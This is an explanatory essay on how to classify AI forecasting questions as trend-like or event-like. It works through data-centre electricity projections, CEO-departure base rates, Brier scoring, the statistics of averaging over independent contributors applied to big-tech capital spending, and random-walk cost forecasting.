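# Criteria for deciding whether an AI forecasting question is trend-like or event-like

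## What it means to sort an AI forecasting question

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a fixed date and stated rules for deciding the answer. People who plan around artificial intelligence, such as grant-makers and grid operators, use these questions to turn vague expectations into checkable numbers. Trend-like questions ask where a measured quantity is heading, such as how much computing power a dollar will buy in 2030. Event-like questions ask whether a particular thing will happen, such as a government banning a product or a company losing its chief executive. Sorting a question means deciding, before the outcome is known, which kind it resembles more. This matters because forecasters approach the two kinds differently.

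### Questions and their rules

Forecasting questions come in three common forms. A yes/no question asks for a probability. A numeric question asks for a quantity, and a good answer gives a range as well as a best guess. A date question asks when something will first happen, and should allow for the possibility that it never will.

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list Sempere drew up for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes yes/no, numeric and date questions. One yes/no question is whether China will invade Taiwan by 2028, which bears on AI because factories in Taiwan make almost all the chips for the largest training runs. A numeric question is how many operations per second per dollar Nvidia's most advanced chip will offer in 2025. A date question is by what year at least 15% of new US patents will cover designs that come mainly from AI. Questions are easy to convert from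 one form to another. For example, the patent question becomes a yes/no question if reworded as whether the share will reach 15% by 2030, or a numeric one if reworded as what the share will be in 2030.

Resolution rules are the written conditions and sources used to decide a question's answer. They matter more than a newcomer would expect, because two forecasters who read them differently are answering different questions. Some conditions require judgment, such as whether a design came "mainly" from AI. Sempere's solution is a "resolution council", a panel that gives its best estimate where no official source exists. Even quantities that sound technical need careful rules. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* uses the example of arithmetic operations per dollar. The rules have to specify the numerical precision, whether a multiplication followed by an addition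 counts as one operation or two, and what counts as a dollar when a chip maker invests in a start-up that spends the money on that maker's chips.

Even careful resolution rules sometimes fail. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 yes/no questions about the last months of 2025 and later resolve them. A human expert checked 100 and found three that needed to be annulled, or thrown out without an answer. In all three, the data source that the rules relied on was unavailable, once because a US government shutdown had halted data collection. The estimated annulment rate is about 4%, compared with roughly 8% historically at Metaculus, a forecasting website with human-written questions. The estimate is based on only three cases and has a wide margin (1.1% to 8.4%), so the comparison is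 suggestive at best.

### Two questions about 2027

A question is trend-like if a forecaster can answer it mainly by projecting a measured quantity from its past values. An example is how much electricity the world's data centres will use in 2027. A question is event-like if its answer depends mainly on whether a particular act, discovery or accident occurs, such as whether the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will still hold the post at the end of 2027.

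For the electricity question, the forecaster starts with data on past consumption. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes widely used estimates. IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, from 2025, put consumption at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, after five years of growth at 12% a year. A follow-up, IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 TWh for 2025. That 17% rise is in line with the agency's projection, though a single year is limited evidence that its projections are reliable.

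The forecaster next needs a projection for a later year. The follow-up projects 950 TWh in 2030. The newest figure is 1,000 TWh, from the agency's November *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. This figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, and does not assume that governments will keep their pledges. A forecast that uses the 1,000 TWh figure is therefore also conditional on those policies.

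These headline figures are for 2030, which leaves 2027 to fill in. With constant yearly growth *g*, the path to 950 TWh satisfies 485 × (1 + *g*)⁵ = 950, so *g* is about 14.4%, and two years of that growth give 485 × 1.144² ≈ 635 TWh. Other simple assumptions give other answers:

| Assumption from 2025 onwards | Data-centre use in 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| 12% a year, the pace of the five years to 2024 | 608 TWh |
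| Constant growth rate, reaching 950 TWh in 2030 | 635 TWh |
| Constant growth rate, reaching 1,000 TWh in 2030 | 648 TWh |
| 17% a year, the pace of 2025 | 664 TWh |
| Equal yearly steps, reaching 950 TWh in 2030 | 671 TWh |
| Equal yearly steps, reaching 1,000 TWh in 2030 | 691 TWh |

The choice between a curve and a straight line changes the answer by 36 TWh, while the revision of the 2030 figure changes it by only 13 TWh. Each of the six values is about 2% of the 30,700 TWh that IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts for the world in 2027.

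Then the forecaster asks what could change the trend. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory chips that AI processors need to last at least until the end of 2027. It also warns that data-centre investment has outgrown company balance sheets, so the pace of building now depends on investor sentiment in capital markets. Both could slow growth, but AI-focused data centres still used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before.

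The short forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns, limits the damage from any of this. According to the IEA, a data centre takes two or three years to get running, so most of the buildings that will draw power in 2027 already exist or are under construction. TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* reports about 120 gigawatts of capacity today and another 120 due before 2030. This doubling is consistent with the doubling in electricity use, but it is weak confirmation because both figures come from the same agency.

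A forecaster might estimate 650 TWh, with a 90% interval of 580 to 730 TWh. The interval is wider than the range in the table because the starting point, present consumption, is itself an estimate that the IEA calls substantially uncertain.

The chief-executive question has no series to extend. The same person held the post yesterday and holds it today, so extrapolating would predict that they never leave. The forecaster can instead start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24 of 200 large technology companies changed chief executive within a year. The base rate of departure is 12%, so the forecast starts at 88% for "still in post". Over two years, the same rate would give 0.88², or about 77%. Now suppose that only 3 of the 50 companies still run by a founder made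 a change. In that reference class the base rate is 6%, so the forecast starts at 94%.

Arithmetic alone can't determine which reference class is right. Tolchard (2022), in *A Guide to Making an Initial Forecast*, written for the forecasting platform RFI, illustrates this problem with an imaginary election. A party has won 55% of elections over its whole history and 30% over the past decade. Tolchard uses both numbers to set a starting range of 30–55%, which brings a forecaster who felt 80% sure down to about 50%. The forecaster then considers the particulars, such as good polls and a weak opponent, and raises the forecast to around 55–65%. Forecasters call the use of past frequencies the outside view and the use of particulars the inside view.

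For OpenAI, the inside view would cover the chief executive's health, relations with the board, lawsuits and rival offers. Few people know much about these, which is a reason to rely mainly on the base rate. A finding by Bosse and colleagues supports this. Among their questions, those about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost invariably resolved "no". An announcement makes a good story, which misleads anyone who hasn't looked up how slowly such institutions move.

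### What the label changes

A forecaster starts a trend-like question by finding the data series and extending it, and an event-like question by finding comparable cases and estimating the chance of a particular act. If they simply extend the present when asked whether a chief executive will leave, they will underestimate the chance of a departure. Treating electricity use as a series of separate acts wastes time on details, because even a very large site of 1 gigawatt, running at full power all year, uses 8.8 TWh, or about 1.4% of the 2027 total.

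The label also determines the form and width of the stated uncertainty. For a trend-like question, the uncertainty is a band around a central value, and the band widens with the forecast horizon. The table's values for 2027 differ by about 14% from lowest to highest, while the IEA's 2025 report has cases for 2035 that range from about 700 TWh, if AI adoption disappoints and bottlenecks persist, to more than 1,700 TWh, if adoption is rapid. An event-like question has no central value, so the probability expresses all of the uncertainty. The chief executive will either be in post or not, and 88% is the chance of the first outcome. Rounding it up to certainty removes the uncertainty from the forecast.

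How much that affects a forecaster's score depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 88% scores (0.88 − 1)² = 0.014 if the chief executive stays and 0.88² = 0.774 if not. A forecaster who rounded up to 100% scores 0 if the chief executive stays and 1 if not. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25.

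The score barely separates good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a great catastrophe, so that one happens every fifty years on average. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who says 2%. Over fifty years that include one catastrophe, the 2% forecaster does better, but by too little to notice, with an average score of 0.0196 against 0.0200 (lower is better).

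Brier scores from different sets of questions also aren't directly comparable. About 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues resolved came out "yes", so answering 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. On a set where 2% come out "yes", answering 2% every time scores 0.02 because the outcomes are more lopsided, not because the forecaster has more skill.

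### The process and the wording

The label "trend-like" or "event-like" can apply to the process in the world or to the question as worded. Data-centre electricity use is a smooth process, but if the question is "Will the IEA report at least 650 TWh for 2027?", a modest revision to one country's statistics could flip the answer. If the threshold were 400 TWh, only a disaster could produce a "no". The process is the same in both cases, but the probability of crossing the threshold depends on how close it is to the expected value.

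A question's grammatical form doesn't show whether it is trend-like or event-like. The set from Bosse and colleagues consists entirely of yes/no questions, including whether coal would supply at least 16.00% of US electricity in October 2025, whether US measles cases would reach 2,000 by the end of that year, and whether New Zealand would formally recognise the State of Palestine. The first two depend on figures that agencies publish regularly, while the third depends on one government's decision.

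Wording can also make a question about hard-to-predict events trend-like. "How many of the 100 largest AI companies will change chief executive in 2027?" is about a total, so a base rate of 12% gives a reasonable first estimate of 12, even though each individual departure is still as hard to foresee. The definitions of trend-like and event-like therefore apply to the question as worded, including its resolution rules. The underlying process is evidence about which label fits.

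### Four criteria

The distinction between trend-like and event-like questions draws on forecasters' advice about base rates, work on whether progress comes from steady grind or sudden insight, and arguments over whether predictability is a matter of degree. The exact pair of terms does not come from Tolchard, Sempere or Bosse and colleagues, though other writers may have used it. Sempere comes close when he calls historical frequencies and trend extrapolation a pillar of forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but he presents them as parts of one method.

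Four criteria, each of them checkable before the outcome, might do the sorting:

- A question is more trend-like when many independent contributors drive the outcome, meaning actors or causes whose surprises do not spring from one another or from a shared cause.
- It is more trend-like when a long record exists, or enough comparable cases for a usable base rate.
- It is more event-like when one decision or accident could change the answer.
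- It is more event-like when resolution turns on a sharp threshold, the value or condition at which the answer switches from no to yes.

The numeric version of the electricity question is trend-like by nearly all of these criteria. The chief-executive question is harder to classify than it looks, because companies replace their chief executives often enough to provide a base rate, but a single board vote could decide the outcome.

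## Counting independent contributors

The first of the four criteria classes a question as more trend-like when its answer is a total to which many separate people or organisations contribute. Some contribute more than a forecaster expected and others less, and these surprises largely cancel in the total. Data-centre electricity use in 2027 meets this criterion when the contributors are individual sites, since even a very large site accounts for a tiny part of the total. The question about OpenAI's chief executive does not meet it, because it concerns only one person and there are no other contributors to offset a surprise.

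### From social statistics to Moore's law

In the nineteenth century, governments began to publish yearly counts of marriages, crimes and deaths, and the counts were surprisingly steady. The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, in his *History of Civilization in England* (1857), took this as evidence that society obeys laws. He noted that people forgot to address about the same number of letters every year. He also cited suicides in London, which averaged about 240 a year and ranged from 213 to 266 over five years, although nobody could have predicted the individual cases.

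The philosopher John Stuart Mill took up Buckle's statistics in a chapter that he added to Book VI of *A System of Logic* in 1862. He was more careful about the conditions. Human acts have general causes, which a whole population shares, and special causes, such as one person's temperament. A yearly count will be nearly constant if it covers enough cases for the special causes to cancel, and if the general causes stay the same in the meantime. (Mill still left room for pivotal decisions. Without Themistocles, he thought, the Greeks would not have won at Salamis.)

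Buckle's figures illustrate the condition about general causes. He blamed the high count of 266 deaths in 1846 on a railway panic, a financial scare that hit many people at once. If the deaths had been unconnected, the count would typically have differed from its average of 240 by about 15, the square root of 240. The excess of 26 is larger than that, though chance alone could have produced it.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, apply similar reasoning to technology by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that people can be confident will succeed with enough effort and money, while insight requires a new and unexpected idea. They think outsiders can often predict grind quite well. Their extreme example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.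 They explain that the efforts of many engineers in many fields average out to fairly predictable exponential growth. Their example of insight is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and they see no good way to predict its date.

They also propose testing such extrapolations by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have appeared. They compare Moore's law with the economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next upheaval from the dates of past ones, such as the industrial revolution. A different climate or less coal in Europe could easily have moved those dates. It is much harder to think of a small change that would have broken Moore's law, unless the law depends on a free market, as some people argue from the history of Soviet computers. If they are right, all those engineers' work has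 a common cause, and averaging over many engineers does not remove its effect.

This is an explanation of why Moore's law is smooth, but Armstrong and colleagues don't measure the averaging. They also caution that grind and insight differ by degree, and that a forecast based on grind is more reliable only if there is a good case that grind is enough.

Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, gives a different reason why a total can be easier to predict than its parts. One example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Under one simple rule, called rule 110, such a row can carry out any computation, so in general the only way to learn what a cell will do is to run the system. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and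 found that the blocks formed a much simpler, predictable system. Since the cells depend on their neighbours, a whole can be predictable even when its parts aren't independent. But an economy is very different from cells that follow one fixed rule, and the usual argument for economic totals is the statistical one.

### How averaging works

Suppose *n* contributors each supply an equal part of a total, and each one's growth differs from the forecast by an independent random amount with standard deviation, or typical size, σ. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the *n* differences has variance *n*σ². The total's growth differs from its forecast by the average of these differences. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves a variance of σ²/*n* and a standard deviation of σ/√*n*.

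If each of 100 equal and independent contributors typically differs from its expected value by 20%, their total typically differs by 20/√100 = 2%. With four contributors, the figure is 20/√4 = 10%. Halving the spread takes four times as many contributors, so each added contributor reduces it by less than the one before.

Real contributors are rarely equal. Let contributor *i* have a share *s*ᵢ of the total, and let every contributor's surprise have the same variance *v*. The total's growth rate is then the share-weighted average of the individual growth rates, and if the surprises are independent, its variance is *v* times the sum of the squared shares. This sum, *H*, is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration. The effective number of contributors is 1/*H*, the number of equal contributors that would give the same *H*. For example, if one company makes half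 of all chips and fifty others make 1% each, then *H* = 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255, so the effective number is 3.9, although there are 51 companies.

Surprises may also move together. Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always move in step. Each pair of different contributors now adds *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ*rv* to the variance, counted once in each order. Because the shares sum to 1, the products *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ over all such pairs sum to 1 − *H*. The variance of the total's growth is therefore

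*vH* + *rv*(1 − *H*) = *v*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*H*].

As the number of equal contributors grows, *H* shrinks towards zero but the *r* stays. The typical surprise in the total can't fall below σ√*r*, which for 20% surprises and *r* = 0.3 is about 11%:

| Correlation *r* | 4 equal contributors | 100 equal contributors | Unlimited number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 11.4% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
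| 0.3 | 13.8% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 15.5% | 15.5% |

Four independent contributors give a steadier total than any number of contributors whose surprises have a correlation of 0.3. With 100 contributors at that correlation, finding another 100 barely changes the total's spread, while learning that the correlation is 0.1 cuts it from 11.1% to 6.6%. So a forecaster who has already counted a few dozen contributors will probably learn more by examining what they have in common than by counting more of them.

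Correlation can also be negative, for instance when companies compete for a fixed supply of chips and the chips one company doesn't get go to another. With four equal contributors and *r* = −0.2, the spread falls to 6.3%.

Having more independent contributors narrows the spread around the forecaster's central expectation, but it doesn't correct an error in that expectation. Someone who expects 12% growth from every contributor when the right figure is 17% will underestimate total growth by five percentage points, however many contributors there are.

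### When a few contributors are very large

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) examines whether shocks to single companies can move a whole economy. The older view was that they can't, because shocks to millions of companies should cancel out. With a million equal-sized companies and 20% shocks to each, the economy would move by only 0.02%.

However, company sizes are extremely unequal. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest company is half as large as the largest, the third-largest is a third as large, and so on. Gabaix proved that in this case the spread of the total falls as 1/log *n*, far more slowly than 1/√*n*. The table gives the effective number for companies that follow the law exactly and have independent 20% surprises.

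| Companies | Effective number under Zipf's law | Spread of the total | Spread if all were equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 16 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 58 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 126 | 1.8% | 0.02% |

Shocks to a million companies of such unequal size average out no better than shocks to 126 equal ones. Gabaix also estimated that shocks specific to the 100 largest US companies account for about a third of the variation in the country's output growth.

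A long list of participants is weak evidence that a question is trend-like. The largest participants' shares of the total matter far more than the number of participants, and those shares are usually easier to find.

### Four companies' capital spending

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend much of theirs on data centres for AI. The question "How much will these four companies together spend on capex in 2026?" looks like a typical trend-like question, because its answer is a number and the companies report capex every quarter.

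All four companies updated or confirmed their plans in October. Alphabet, Google's owner, kept its range at $195–205 billion (TheWrap, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026). Amazon repeated its figure of roughly $220 billion (The Business Times, *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*, 2026). Meta (2026) expects $135–145 billion. Microsoft projects about $170 billion for the calendar year (ETV Bharat, *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn*, 2026). The table uses the midpoint of each range. Its figures for the plans at the start of the year come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running tally of these companies' spending.

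| Company | Plan at start of 2026 ($bn) | Plan in October ($bn) | Change | Share of October total | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | +10% | 30.1% | 0.091 |
| Alphabet | 180 | 200 | +11% | 27.4% | 0.075 |
| Microsoft | 140 | 170 | +21% | 23.3% | 0.054 |
| Meta | 125 | 140 | +12% | 19.2% | 0.037 |
| Total | 645 | 730 | +13% | 100% | 0.257 |

The effective number of contributors is 1/0.257, or about 3.9, close to the maximum of four for four companies. It stays between 3.87 and 3.91 wherever Alphabet and Meta fall in their ranges. The companies don't define capex identically (Meta, for example, includes principal payments on finance leases, which are long-term rentals that resemble purchases), but differences of a few percent would barely change the result.

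With independent surprises of 20% each, the total would typically be off by 10.1%, or $74 billion. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be off by 13.9%, or $101 billion. A forecaster in January faced roughly that much uncertainty. By the end of October, the four companies had already spent more than $515 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, leaving about $215 billion. If the remaining spending is divided in the same proportions, the 13.9% applies only to that $215 billion and comes to $30 billion, or 4% of the year's total. The question had become easier because most of the year was over, not because it had more independent contributors.

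The changes companies made to their plans during the year provide a rough check on independence. All four companies raised their plans, and the typical change (the root mean square) was 14%. If the changes had been independent, a typical change in the total would have been about 7%, or $47 billion. The total actually changed by 13%, or $85 billion, which is nearly as large as the typical change for a single company. Solving the formula for *r* gives about 0.8.

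That number is not very reliable. It comes from one year, and four independent companies would all move in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Microsoft's starting figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate. Companies may also habitually announce low figures and raise them later, in which case a forecaster who knew this would have expected part of the increase. Still, the changes look more like one shared surprise than four separate ones.

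### Shared suppliers, investors and methods

One shared cause is the price of components. Amazon raised its spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the main reason was the higher cost of memory chips, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. The other three companies need memory chips too, so the shortage the IEA describes affects all four. A shortage can raise the companies' spending while lowering the number of servers they get for it, so the direction of the effect depends on whether the question is about spending or servers.

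Some supply problems affect fewer companies. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the projected $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Microsoft then cut its plan for the year by $5 billion. In the same month, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and the other two companies changed nothing. The combined midpoint for all four fell only 0.3%, from $732.5 billion to $730 billion. Here the surprises did cancel, much as one would expect from the criterion.

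The companies also depend increasingly on the same investors. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and capital spending, at $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down 70% from a year earlier. For Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, it was negative in the latest quarter. Companies with negative free cash flow must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. In late October, investors turned against several of the four within days. The Business Times reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day, that Amazon's shares fell 7% in late trading, and that Meta's had fallen 10% since its results. None of the four cut its 2026 spending plan in response, but this shared shock could still affect spending in 2027 if raising money becomes expensive for all of them at once.

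Suppliers and investors may be the same companies. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, says chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's planned $95 billion sale of securities. If this is right, a bad year for chip makers would affect Meta's funding as well as its purchases.

Shared methods are harder to see in company accounts. Meta told investors that its AI product Muse needs a great deal of computing power, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. AI developers learn from one another's techniques, so a gain of that size could spread, and all four companies would then have to reconsider how much hardware they need. They would probably all change their plans in the same direction, though it isn't obvious which, because cheaper AI might attract enough new use to offset the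 savings.

Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely in 2027 unless the AI market slows considerably. With the same shares and 20% surprises, the spread around $1 trillion would be about $101 billion if the companies' surprises were independent, $139 billion if their correlation were 0.3, and $185 billion if it were 0.8. Such a slowdown would be a shared cause, since it would presumably affect all four budgets.

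### When contributions do not add up

Some questions involve many contributors but don't add up their contributions. The answer to "Which developer will be the first to do X?" is a single developer, however many try, and the answer to "When will the first developer do X?" depends only on the fastest.

Suppose each developer has the same constant chance of success per year, λ, and works independently of the others. The probability that a given developer has not succeeded after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and the average wait is 1/λ. The probability that none of the *n* developers has succeeded is the product of *n* such terms, e^(−*n*λ*t*). This is the formula for a single developer with *n*λ in place of λ, so the first success takes 1/(*n*λ) years on average.

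The developers' success rates λᵢ may differ, and Λ is their sum. The probability that no one has succeeded by time *t* and developer *i* then succeeds in a short interval d*t* is λᵢe^(−Λ*t*)d*t*. Adding this up over all times gives the probability that developer *i* succeeds first, λᵢ/Λ, which is 1/*n* if the rates are equal. The table shows both results for developers who would each take ten years on average working alone.

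| Developers | Average wait for the first success | 90% interval | Chance that a named developer is first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 years | 6 months to 30 years | 100% |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 7 weeks to 7.5 years | 25% |
| 10 | 1 year | 19 days to 3 years | 10% |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 2 days to 16 weeks | 1% |

More attempts narrow the range of likely dates for the first success, but they make it harder to predict which attempt will succeed first. The interval for the wait gets shorter in years only because the whole wait gets shorter, and its upper end remains about 58 times its lower end in every row. When contributions add up to a total, by contrast, adding contributors shrinks the spread as a proportion of that total.

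Concentration also makes the winner of a race easier to predict, whereas it makes a total harder to predict. If one developer has 60% of the combined rate, a forecaster can name it as the winner with 60% confidence. When *H* is calculated from the developers' shares of the combined rate, it is the chance that two independent runs of the race would have the same winner.

A shared obstacle limits how much additional developers help in predicting a date, just as correlation limits how much additional contributors help in predicting a total. If there is a 30% chance that the task is beyond the methods every developer uses, the probability that any of them succeeds can't exceed 70%, however many try. The Riemann hypothesis has attracted many attempts since 1859, but the number of attempts has been little help in predicting when it will be solved.

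The assumption of a constant chance per year suits insight better than grind. Someone waiting for an idea may be no closer after five years, while someone working through a list of known steps makes progress each year. Suppose the task consists of 100 steps in sequence, each with a random duration that averages a tenth of a year. The task still takes ten years on average, but its standard deviation falls from ten years to one because the delays in separate steps average out. The first of ten such developers would finish after about eight and a half years, give or take about seven months. In grind, the contributors that matter are the steps, so a single developer's project can be fairly predictable if it has enough of them.

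Many AI questions are about records, such as the best score that any model will achieve on a test by a given date. A record is a maximum, and independent variation cancels out less in a maximum than in an average. Suppose that independent developers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation is then 1 point for the average of 100 scores and about 4.3 points for the best of 100. A record that many developers compete for is therefore somewhat trend-like, but much less so than the average of their scores.

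### What counts as one contributor

The result depends on what counts as a contributor, and there are often several options. Capital spending has an effective number of 3.9 if companies are the contributors, but building projects could be counted instead. Fitzgerald mentions two data-centre projects connected with Meta, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion together. At that average price, $730 billion would pay for about 36 projects, and independent surprises of 20% would give a spread of 3.3%, compared with 10.1% when counting companies. Someone who thinks a single chip maker limits everybody would count one contributor and use the full 20%.

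The sensible unit to count is the smallest one whose surprises have separate causes. Projects within a company share a budget and a board, so the company is a better unit than the project. Choosing the unit takes judgment about causes, which the formula can't supply. The effective number also depends on how the question is worded. According to Finance.ua, SpaceX plans $88 billion of capital spending this year, and a question about five companies including SpaceX would have an effective number of 4.6.

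Contributors are even harder to count for Moore's law. Armstrong and colleagues don't say how many engineers contribute or how large each one's share is, and it's hard to see how anyone could. If a forecaster infers from a smooth curve that there must be many independent contributors, the count adds no evidence beyond the curve. Many engineers may also depend on the same few factories, and a war over Taiwan would interrupt the work of chip designers all over the world.

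A count of independent contributors is most convincing when the contributors have different suppliers, investors and methods, and when someone can check this without looking at the outcome. Few totals at the frontier of AI fit that description well. Totals further from the frontier, such as the number of small businesses that pay for an AI service, probably fit it better, although a price rise by one popular supplier could affect most of those businesses.

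Even a good estimate of the correlation may not hold in a crisis. Sornette argues that financial crashes arise from mechanisms that amplify collective behaviour, such as herding among investors, and so aren't just larger versions of ordinary losses. In the formula, this means a jump in *r*. A rise from 0.1 to 0.8 would increase the typical surprise in the total from 11.5% to 18.5% for the four companies, and from 6.6% to 17.9% for 100 equal companies. The larger group loses much more of its advantage, and a forecaster with data only from calm years couldn't estimate the higher correlation.

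## Base rates and long records

Under the second criterion, a question is more trend-like if it has a long record or enough comparable cases for a usable base rate. Unlike a count of independent contributors, this criterion requires no theory of what causes the outcome. An insurer can price car insurance without knowing why any particular driver will crash, as long as it has records of many similar drivers.

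The best argument for this criterion is that past outcomes reflect every cause at work, including causes nobody has identified. Beck makes this argument in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for Metaculus, and warns that people neglect base rates when they have a vivid description. He describes a 1973 experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people short personality sketches. They told one group that the sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. People mostly ignored these proportions when they judged whether a sketch described an engineer.

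The proportions should have mattered a lot. Suppose a sketch fits engineers four times as often as lawyers. The probability that it describes an engineer is 63% if 30 of the 100 people are engineers, and 90% if 70 are.

### Tasks on which experts do well

Research on expert judgment gives the criterion some support. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the main finding of this research is that the quality of experts' judgments depends mostly on the task. They reproduce a table by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed features of tasks on which experts do well or badly. These six rows matter most for forecasting:

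| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
| --- | --- |
| The task is repetitive | The task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem can be broken into parts | The problem can't be broken into parts |
| The decision is about things | The decision is about behaviour |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |

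Repetition and feedback both require many similar cases. A weather forecaster predicts tomorrow's rain every day and learns the answer a day later. Someone who predicts the year of human-level AI makes one prediction and may wait decades for the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore expected AI date predictions to be poor, since the task has only one clearly favourable feature from Shanteau's table, which is that people expect errors. They checked this against a collection of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of all predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

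These results show directly that the predictions disagree, and indirectly that some are far off, since dates that far apart can't all be nearly right. They don't show how much of the problem comes from a lack of feedback, because AI date predictions also have most of the other unfavourable features.

Feedback also isn't always enough to correct forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, mention that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, even though the real costs were known each time a new plant was built. They suggest that experts may copy one another or have a stake in the answer. They propose instead to extend the record by a fixed rule, which anyone can test on past data.

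### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond's rule applies to quantities, in their case the cost of a technology. Costs tend to change by proportions, so they work with the logarithm of the cost, *y*. Each year it changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock *n*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

This is a random walk with drift. *K*, the standard deviation of the shocks, measures how much the yearly changes vary. For solar panels, the paper estimates a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. The cost falls by about 10% in a typical year, but with shocks of that size it would rise in about one year in four.

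A random walk differs from a fixed trend line in how surprises affect later forecasts. If a shortage makes panels more expensive this year, a forecaster using a trend line expects the cost to return to the line, so the forecast for later years does not change. In a random walk, the increase is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the higher cost and surprises accumulate over time.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and adds τ times that estimate to the present value. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

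- The τ future shocks each add a variance of *K*², which makes τ*K*² in total.
- The estimated drift is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecaster multiplies it by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives τ²*K*²/*m*.

The past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add:

forecast-error variance = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

With 7 past changes and a forecast horizon of ten years, the variance is *K*²(10 + 100/7), or 24.3*K*². With 30 past changes, it is 13.3*K*². At a horizon of one year, the two values are 1.14*K*² and 1.03*K*², so the extra 23 years of data barely help. Even with an infinitely long record, the variance at ten years would be 10*K*², because more past data doesn't reduce the variance from future shocks.

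Error in the estimated drift and error from future shocks are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the record length *m*. When the horizon is longer than the record, the drift error is larger. A "long" record in this criterion is therefore one that is long relative to the forecast horizon.

These figures assume that *K* is known. In practice a forecaster has to estimate it from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). That factor is 1.5 for 7 changes and 1.07 for 30. A short record is therefore a disadvantage even at a horizon of one year, because it makes the size of a normal surprise hard to estimate.

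### Testing the rule on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the rule by hindcasting, or making forecasts from past dates using only the data available at the time. Their data covered 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and beer. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on 5 past changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead.

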